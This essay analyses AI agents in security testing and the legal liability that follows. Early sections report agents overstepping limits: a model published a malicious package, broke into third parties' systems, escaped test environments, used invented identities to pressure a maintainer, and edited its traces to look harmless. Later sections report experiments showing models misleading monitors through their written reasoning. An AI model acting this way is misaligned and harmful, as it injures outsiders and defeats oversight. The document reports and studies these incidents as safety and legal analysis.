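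Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

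An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. It ran many tests to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It took neighbouring computers for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

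In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and noted that its newest model had stopped unprompted. It withdrew much of this in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

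The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, and it never questioned in its written reasoning whether it was authorized to.

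Anthropic changed its mind because of two experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% of it that way. The researchers also replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had stopped. It stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop, the most reassuring fact in the July account, may have been luck. A model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still stop eventually, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the steps are independent enough for that.

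Opus 4.7's mistake is the most relevant to disclosure policies. An operator who sends an agent to test a live company will not usually tell it that the company is fictional, so the agent has less reason to think it is in a simulation. It still has to work out whose system it has reached and whether the owner agreed. Opus 4.7 inferred permission from a matching name and from being able to reach the website. When Anthropic's researchers paused the run and asked whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorized it, and whether the authorization covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had none. The model could find the right answer when questioned, but in replays it raised the question of ownership or authorization by itself only 1.5% of the time.

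### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behaviour in tests that deliberately gave agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

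In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who reviews changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

AISI mainly attributes the agents' out-of-scope actions to their persistence in pursuing the task it had set. The task was hard, and in some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the intended scope. But some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts explain only part of the behavior.

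AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the open internet against them. It wrote that the need for such instructions had previously been unclear for models with alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as people intend. The agents went ahead with actions their instructions didn't address, and an operator should expect that an agent may do the same with actions a disclosure policy doesn't cover.

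### How far the incidents can be generalised

Both organisations had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in their public models. Anthropic had also told its models something false about the internet, and neither organisation had stated explicitly what was off limits. The incidents are few and involve different models in different exercises, so they do not show how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

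Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack". This is less reassuring for security testing, because an operator such as CodeWall instructs its agent to do almost exactly that. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but they react to offensive work in general, so they cannot distinguish tests that a system's owner has invited from those it hasn't. When Anthropic tested the classifiers on the records, they triggered on the opening description of the exercise, before the model had done anything wrong.

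Most of the analysis also comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI was sharing its records with METR in October. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published that month, was based solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August, so it is not a check on either organisation's account.

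### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study of the attempt on the open-source project, tested whether an agent that can state a limit will also respect it. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it whether the attack was in scope and would do harm.

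With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition therefore reduced attacks far more than the 16 additions, from which the model could have worked out the prohibition itself.

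Other models also gave answers that did not match their conduct. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models.

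An operator might check an agent by having it read a disclosure policy and answer questions about the policy's scope. These results suggest that a perfect score would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves forty steps into a difficult security test.

An explicit reminder of a rule can become less effective within a few steps. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had done one step of its own work since the reminder, and in 40% when it had done three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents Anthropic studied in depth. A policy that an agent reads only once, at the start of a run lasting thousands of steps, is likely to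 influence its later actions much less than these reminders did.

Another of Anthropic's experiments most closely resembles an agent encountering a website's own rules. Researchers replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company, adding a different piece of text each time.

| Text added | Whose words they represent | Replays in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69% |
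| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | A public registry | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system stating that access is not permitted | The system owner | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A forceful note in the user's turn prohibiting access | The operator | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference because the model had already accepted that. The owner's notice cut the activity by about two-thirds, and the operator's order ended it. These results are encouraging for owners who publish clear refusals, but the experiment covers only one model at one point in one run. A banner shown at the moment of access is also easier for an agent to obey than a policy on another page.

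Mythos 5 also changed its behavior in response to information, but only when the information was unambiguous. Certificates and other signs of a real system made the model more likely to write that the internet might be real, but did not change what it did. A single line identifying the host as live and "not an emulated service" always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. AISI's 16 additions were less effective, perhaps because they came later, when the model had already committed to the attack.

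Later models did better in Anthropic's simulated tests, in which the only solution to an exercise lay outside the stated scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate test with ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of a closed environment 59% of the time, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

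These percentages probably overstate the risk in a fixed environment, because the program running the tests was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was fake, which it was. Still, a rate near one in three is too high for an operator to rely on the agent's judgment as the safeguard.

Assigning a second AI to watch the first does not necessarily solve the problem. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. An agent that wrongly concludes that a policy covers a server could mislead its monitor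 in the same way. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the Mythos 5 behaviour.

### When the page an agent finds is a policy

Developers have rules about whose instructions a model should follow. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, give no authority by default to instructions in web pages or other material that a tool returns. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not treat them as commands. Without such rules, anyone able to publish a web page could take control of the agents that read it.

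In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the instructions and used them. Nobody with authority over the test had approved the accounts.

A disclosure policy is also text that an agent finds, so by default it is information about whether the owner consents, not an instruction to act. An agent needs both its operator's instruction to do the work and the owner's permission to do it on that computer.

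Suppose an operator tells an agent to test a retailer's customer website, and the retailer's policy allows testing of both the website and the payroll system. The policy is good evidence that a payroll test would be authorized, but it gives the agent no reason to run one, because the operator asked only for the website. The operator may have left payroll out because it lacks the insurance for it or does not want anybody's salary in its logs.

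Suppose the operator says "test everything the retailer owns", but the retailer's policy excludes payroll. The agent can tell from the exclusion, even though it is not an order, that the retailer has not agreed to payroll testing. The operator cannot agree on the retailer's behalf, so the agent should leave payroll alone unless the operator can point to some other permission, such as a signed contract with the retailer.

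In the experiment with Opus 4.7, the operator's note had more effect than the owner's banner. An agent should give the operator priority when deciding whose commands to follow, but the owner's refusal should be enough to settle the question of consent. Some of what the model still did after seeing the banner was harmless, such as browsing public pages, which visitors can usually do without special permission.

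An operator can give a policy more force by telling the agent to follow it, for example with "follow the rules in this company's disclosure policy, and stop if you are unsure". The policy's limits then bind the agent as the operator's instructions. Selecting a company because it has a policy, as Paul Price did, does not tell the agent to obey that policy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises people who run cyber evaluations to state what is in and out of scope in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, as one did in Anthropic's own tests, the model has to infer what its operator wanted.

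Even an adopted policy can mislead an agent in several ways:

- **It may be a forgery.** Somebody who wants a rival's systems attacked could publish a generous policy in the rival's name. A page on the owner's own domain is better evidence than a copy elsewhere, though not if visitors can edit that page.
- **It may be out of date.** An agent should fetch the current version before it starts and keep a dated copy.
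- **It may belong to another company.** Opus 4.7 confused two businesses with similar names. Even the right business's policy cannot open computers that a supplier runs.

An agent should require more evidence for a page that expands its permissions than for one that restricts them. Obeying a forged restriction wastes some of the operator's testing time, but acting on a forged invitation means breaking into the computer of someone who never agreed. The agent should likewise be careful with odd requests in a policy that looks genuine. An instruction to send all findings to an unfamiliar address could be the owner's ordinary procedure or a way to collect unfixed flaws, so the agent should check with its operator before complying.

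Checking is possible only if the operator has given the agent a way to pause or give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task and could not. Anthropic tested the effect of an exit on the internal research model by telling it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model's target disappeared, the model gave up within four steps every time. When the replay began at the later point where the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time.

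## Who is liable when the permission fails

An agent that misreads a disclosure policy can break into a computer that its operator had no permission to test. Nobody can fine the agent or send it to prison, so prosecutors and injured parties must hold a person or company responsible. The operator is the most obvious choice because it started the agent. But the developer may have built the agent badly, the platform hosting the policy may have listed the wrong systems, and the computer's owner may have left its database open to the internet.

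Courts have barely begun to deal with these questions. In July 2026 Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for hacking that an AI agent carried out by itself.

### What the operator must have intended

Section 1030(a)(2) covers only intentional access, so an operator who was careless has not committed this offence. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody meant the agent to enter the system and knew the facts that made the entry unauthorized.

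Courts sometimes treat defendants who avoided learning a fact as if they knew it, which lawyers call wilful blindness. The leading case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. A subsidiary of Global-Tech copied a rival's fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated the subsidiary as if it had known that sales of the copy infringed a patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

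An operator would be wilfully blind if it strongly suspected that the policy excluded the target and avoided reading it for that reason. Failing to read the policy does not by itself meet either condition, because the operator may have assumed that the policy allows testing. Turning off an agent's logs after an earlier run had gone out of scope would be strong evidence of wilful blindness.

Alston & Bird distinguishes three cases by what the operator told the agent to do. In the easiest case, an operator orders an agent to break into the systems of a company that has refused testing. The operator has the criminal intent, and using software to carry it out doesn't change the operator's liability.

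Liability is harder to assign when the operator gives the agent a vague goal, such as "find serious flaws at large companies and prove that they are real". Alston & Bird expects courts to ask whether unauthorized access was a sufficiently foreseeable result of the instruction. But foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and a court that relied on it alone would punish carelessness as if it were intent. In a criminal case, the fact that an operator should have foreseen the access matters mainly as evidence that it did.

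Suppose an operator knows from its own tests that its agent goes out of scope in 5% of runs, and sends the agent to 100 companies. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one unauthorized intrusion is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The operator can be almost certain that an intrusion will happen without expecting one at any particular company. Criminal law rarely treats such statistical certainty as intent. For example, a builder who knows that a worker will probably die during the construction of a huge bridge is not guilty of intentional killing. An operator who could have reduced the 5% rate at little expense may be reckless, but § 1030(a)(2) does not punish recklessness.

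In the remaining case, the operator could not reasonably have anticipated the intrusion. Alston & Bird thinks intent would be substantially harder to prove here, unless the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the agent excessive permissions. But Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argued that only the first company whose agent hacked somebody could say it did not know this might happen. His argument is persuasive about negligence but less so about intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes break in without knowing that its own agent is about to.

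Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around the problem in *AI Gone Rogue*. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage", and they argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off could be reckless. But under that provision only the damage can be reckless, and the access must still be intentional. The access was also intentional in the precedents they cite. Robert Morris meant his self-copying program to enter other people's computers, and in *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) the carmaker deliberately sent the software update that allegedly caused the damage.

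### An honest mistake about the policy

An operator who sincerely but wrongly believes that a policy covers a system would probably lack the intent that the CFAA requires. Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, but that principle applies to mistakes about what the CFAA means, and the scope of McKinsey's permission is a fact about McKinsey. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court distinguished ignorance of a criminal statute from a mistake about some other legal matter that leads defendants to misunderstand what they are doing. Misreading a list of permitted systems is the second kind of mistake. An operator who knew that the policy excluded Lilli but thought well-meant hacking was legal would not have this defence.

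The mistake does not have to be reasonable, but the jury has to believe that the operator made it. The clearer the policy, the less likely a jury is to believe that.

If an agent misreads a policy, the misreading is not itself a defence, because criminal law is concerned with what people believed. The relevant belief is the operator's belief that the agent would read policies correctly, which is credible if the operator tested the agent on real policies and built the policies' limits into its controls. Without such checks the operator was careless, but prosecutors might still be unable to prove that the operator knew the access was unauthorized.

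This creates a bad incentive for operators to leave reading the policy to software. An operator who reads that Lilli is out of scope and attacks it anyway has a guilty state of mind, but one who relies on software to read the policy may not. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly corrects this, since it does not cover an operator who never thought about whether the target was in scope.

### Civil claims against the operator

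A civil claim under the CFAA requires the same intent and usually a loss of at least $5,000, but the standard of proof is lower. Congress defined loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system.

As an invented example, suppose an owner hires a forensics firm for 60 hours at $400 an hour:

60 hours × $400 = $24,000

This is nearly five times the $5,000 threshold, which the owner would have reached after 12.5 hours. The cost of fixing the flaw would be harder to count, because a repaired system is better than the one the agent found. An owner who relies only on the threshold can recover economic damages but nothing for distress or embarrassment. McKinsey, which used an outside forensics firm, could probably meet the threshold.

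The owner can also bring claims under state law, such as negligence, which requires showing that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, so operators who ignored HackerOne's hackbot rules or gave the agent no list of permitted systems would have a weak argument that they took it. The main obstacle for the owner is that many states do not let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence. Negligence law readily covers destroyed equipment, but it may not cover the cost of an investigation if that is the owner's only loss.

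Operators also need reliable records to show that they took care. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's incident edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. The firm advises companies to consider independent logs that an agent cannot change.

Trespass to chattels requires intentional interference with someone's property, but not an intention to do wrong. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a mistaken belief in the owner's consent is no defence unless the owner induced the mistake. An ambiguous disclosure policy might induce such a mistake. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the owner must also show damage to the computer or impairment of its functioning, which an agent that only reads a database may not cause.

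| Claim | What the claimant must prove about the operator | Harm usually required | Effect of an honest mistake about permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, § 1030(a)(2) | Intentional unauthorized access | $5,000 of loss in a year | Probably defeats the claim |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Injury or property damage | Helps only if the mistake was reasonable |
| Trespass to chattels | Intentional use of the owner's computer | Damage or impairment | No defence, unless the owner induced it |
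| Contract | Breach of an agreed term | Financial loss, for substantial damages | Usually no defence |

Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate claim when an agent violates a platform's terms. GitHub confirmed that the activity in the UK incident broke its terms. But it is not obvious how software can agree to terms.

### Software in agency and contract law

An AI system may be called an "agent", but in law an agent is a person or organisation that has agreed to act for someone else under that party's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) expressly excludes computer programs, describing them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

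If a security firm's employee carelessly accesses the wrong server while doing the job, the firm is liable even if it trained and supervised the employee perfectly. If the firm's software accesses the wrong server, there is no employee whose wrong can be attributed to the firm, so the victim has to show that the firm's own conduct was at fault or rely on some other rule.

Similarly, the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, but a program's outputs are only evidence of what people at the company could have known. If an agent writes "this system is out of scope" in its log and continues while its operator is asleep, the operator may therefore not have a guilty state of mind. The operator also can't adopt the agent's honest mistake as its own.

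Under contract law, software can form a contract even if no person knew what it was doing or reviewed the terms. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every state has adopted, provides this rule. The user is the party to the contract, so the software does not need to be an agent in the legal sense. New York, where McKinsey has its headquarters, has not adopted the Act. A federal statute has a similar rule, but it applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind.

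Some disclosure policies only give permission, while others offer a bounty or a promise not to sue in return for following certain rules. If an agent reads such an offer and starts testing, it may have accepted the offer on its operator's behalf. The operator would then gain the owner's promise but would also have to follow the rules on confidentiality and personal data, even if nobody at the company had read the policy.

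Section 14 removes only one objection, and the owner still has to show that the tester had notice of the terms and agreed to them. Courts often refuse to enforce terms behind an inconspicuous link, because visitors may never have seen them. An agent's log may prove that it fetched the whole policy and processed every line, which is better evidence of notice than most human visitors leave.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

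The OpenAI incident of July 2026 raised these issues even though no disclosure policy was in dispute. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards off. Agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's staff first connected the intrusion to their test on the weekend of 18 July and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI.

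Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Johnson's article includes both this remark and the main reply to it, which is that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Ohm's substitution changes the legal question, because employees have intentions and knowledge that the law can attribute to a company.

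Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive instead wanted $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, seeking a court order rather than damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

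Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports the nonprofit LASST's allegation that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing access to them, without permission. LASST brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators and the public. This argument has some support, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a medical association to rely on diverted staff time in a case against the insurer Aetna.

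LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. If a plaintiff in a civil case alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used that AI may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 removes an excuse, but it does not make anybody liable. A defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. LASST must also prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which AB 316 does not presume. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

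That point may depend on the timing. LASST says that agents had reached the internet by 26 May through a software tool in the test environment. It also says that OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. If staff understood on 5 July that agents had used the tool to escape, restarting the tests looks much worse than if they thought they had fixed an ordinary fault. Even then, LASST would have to show that staff expected the agents to break into someone else's computers.

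The order LASST wants would have a similar limit. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorization, including through agents, so an escape that nobody at OpenAI expected might not violate it.

State governments have mostly avoided the question of who accessed Hugging Face. In August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena under the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

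California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. These claims concern decisions people made before the intrusion, such as testing without adequate safeguards, so Bonta does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

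*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI called LASST's case "completely without merit" and said California seemed to be singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No criminal charge or settlement over the incident appears to have become public.

### The developer and the EU directive

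OpenAI was both developer and operator. A developer has more defences when a separate company operates the agent. Victims cannot sue under the CFAA for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so those who blame a badly designed model have to use state law. It would also be hard to convict the company that supplied CodeWall's model of aiding a crime, because aiding generally requires intending the crime, and selling a model that customers may misuse is not enough. The case against a developer is stronger if it built the agent for attacks, knew that the agent ignored limits and sold it without a warning.

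The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and a court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

But the directive covers very little of the harm in a case like McKinsey's. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. It does not compensate purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy. McKinsey could not use it to recover forensic costs, and employees could not claim if an agent had only read their searches. A person might have a claim if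 a defective agent deleted their family photos.

The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers. It does not cover an operator who only uses an agent, though an operator who substantially modifies the agent may count as a manufacturer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against operators depend mostly on national law.

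### The platform and the owner

A disclosure platform is the least likely defendant. HackerOne, for example, does not enter its customers' systems, and its rules hold members responsible for their agents. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a website from civil liability for publishing what someone else wrote, which would include a customer's policy, but it would not protect a platform from liability for its own mistakes. If a platform converted a policy into a list of systems that agents may test and added a server the customer had excluded, a tester could cite the list as evidence of an honest mistake, and the customer might sue the platform under their contract.

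A computer's owner may be liable to the people whose data it holds. If McKinsey left employees' records open to anyone on the internet, an employee could argue that the firm failed to protect those records, whether or not CodeWall had permission to look. Poor security does not authorize an intruder, but in a negligence case a court may divide responsibility between the owner and the intruder.

Owners also face legal risk if they later describe an intrusion as authorized. In 2016 intruders took data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid the intruders $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction and rejected his argument that the agreements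 had retroactively authorized the access. An owner may therefore forgive a tester whose agent went too far, but should not claim afterwards to have authorized what the agent did.

### Three versions of the McKinsey case

Suppose McKinsey's policy covered Lilli and allowed automated testing, and the agent stopped as soon as it had confirmed the database flaw. CodeWall would then have committed no offence under § 1030(a)(2), and McKinsey's consent would also defeat a claim for trespass. McKinsey would bear its own forensic costs because it had published the invitation to test. If the agent had retrieved an employee's message in the process, that employee might still have a privacy claim, though probably a weak one if a single record was enough to confirm the flaw.

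Suppose the policy covered Lilli but prohibited automation. That prohibition is a condition on how to test, so a criminal charge against CodeWall would fit badly with *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's charging policy. If the policy formed a contract, McKinsey would have a better claim for breach, but its damages would be limited to the loss caused by the automation, such as extra hours spent distinguishing the agent's traffic from a real attack. McKinsey might recover almost nothing if testing by hand would have led to the same investigation. Losing the safe harbor would harm CodeWall more than paying the damages.

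In the worst case, the agent follows a storage link from Lilli and breaks into a cloud supplier's server. McKinsey's policy gives CodeWall no defence against the supplier. Criminal liability would depend on whether Price knew that the agent was likely to leave McKinsey's systems. For negligence, the supplier would need to show only that a careful operator would have blocked unknown servers. That seems easy, but the supplier might also have to overcome the bar on claims for purely financial losses.

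The result changes if McKinsey had mistakenly listed the supplier's server as its own. CodeWall would then have honestly, and probably reasonably, believed it had permission, which should defeat a criminal charge and a CFAA suit. But the supplier could still win a trespass claim if the server was damaged or impaired, because CodeWall deliberately aimed the agent at that server and the supplier did nothing to induce the mistake. CodeWall could then try to recover from McKinsey what it had to pay the supplier.

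### Proposals for a different rule

A careful operator may owe nothing when its agent intrudes on a computer, even if it would have been liable for the same intrusion by an employee. One response is strict liability, under which operators pay for the harm their agents cause, however careful they were. The law already treats keepers of wild animals this way. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for strict liability in a related setting, the development of advanced AI systems.

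Strict liability would spare the supplier in the cloud example from investigating how CodeWall had configured its agent. It would also encourage operators to buy insurance, and insurers might demand better controls. But it would discourage some useful testing, because operators would pay for every accident while owners benefit from the flaws that testing finds. A small operator such as CodeWall may also be unable to pay.

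Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a more moderate proposal in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Since AI systems have no intentions that a court can examine, Ayres and Balkin would judge these systems by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

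For disclosure policies, this would mean comparing the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable human tester who had read the same policy. If that tester would have stopped at the cloud supplier's login page and the agent did not, the operator would be liable. Operators would gain no advantage by leaving the reading to software, but they would not be liable when even a careful person would have misread the policy. The right standard is less clear once agents read policies better than people do. Objective standards also suit compensation better than punishment, because they could send someone to prison for a mistake that only the software made.

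*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, focuses on prevention and argues that developers should design agents to refuse seriously illegal acts even when the operator orders them. It suggests that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. This would help when the operator is malicious, inattentive or bankrupt, since a right to damages is then worth little.

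An agent can follow the law only as far as someone can determine what it requires. An agent told to obey the CFAA would have to decide whether written limits count as gates and whether silence permits automation, and courts and lawyers disagree on both questions. It could resolve doubt by asking the owner, which would prevent many intrusions but also some lawful tests. The agent would also have to act on its own conclusions, which Mythos 5 often failed to do.

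Ayres and Balkin's approach seems the best basis for compensation for mistakes about disclosure policies. The operator chooses the agent and profits from the test, so it should owe at least as much care as if it had sent an employee. A duty on agents to refuse clear violations would complement that rule but could not replace it while agents still misjudge what they are permitted to do.

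## Whether policies can be written for agents to follow

Two of the main unknowns in the McKinsey case are whether the company's disclosure policy covered Lilli and whether it allowed an agent to test unattended. A company can answer both questions in two lines, so clearer policies would remove much of the dispute about what an owner has permitted. They would do less to clarify the legal effect of breaking a rule, and they cannot make an agent follow the rules.

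### Files that agents already read

A security.txt file, at a standard address on a website, tells researchers where to report flaws. It must give a contact and an expiry date, and it may link to a disclosure policy. Software can find and read the file with one request, so an agent can conveniently use it to filter for companies with such policies. But *RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich), which defines the format, warns researchers not to assume that the file's presence or absence "grants or denies permission for security testing". It says that permission may come from the linked policy or from a new field in the file.

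The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, once considered such a field. An early draft, *A Method for Web Security Policies*, lists a field called "Permission", which the final version lacks. Anyone can propose a new field, but researchers must ignore fields they do not support. That rule is harmless if the field grants permission, because an older agent would only miss the permission. If the field prohibited agents, an older agent would ignore the prohibition and continue.

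Since 1994, site owners have used the better-known file robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, to stay away from parts of a site. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says crawlers "are requested to honor" the file's rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". It advises owners who want to control access to use a real security measure, such as a password, and warns that listing a private path in the file reveals it to everyone.

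A crawler looks in robots.txt for rules addressed to it by name or, if there are none, for rules addressed to everyone. It obeys the most specific rule that matches the page, and if no rule matches, it may fetch the page. This default suits public web pages but would be dangerous in security testing. An agent that read disclosure policies this way would treat every unlisted server as open to testing, even though an owner who lists two servers has not agreed to an attack on a third.

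In December 2025, a federal judge in New York also declined to treat robots.txt as a barrier. Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files and so violating the DMCA's ban on bypassing access controls. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A crawler can ignore the file without getting past anything. The ruling concerns copyright law and binds no other court, but its reasoning fits the gates test in *Van Buren*, so a CFAA claim based only on robots.txt would probably fail too. The file could still help prove that an operator knew what the owner wanted.

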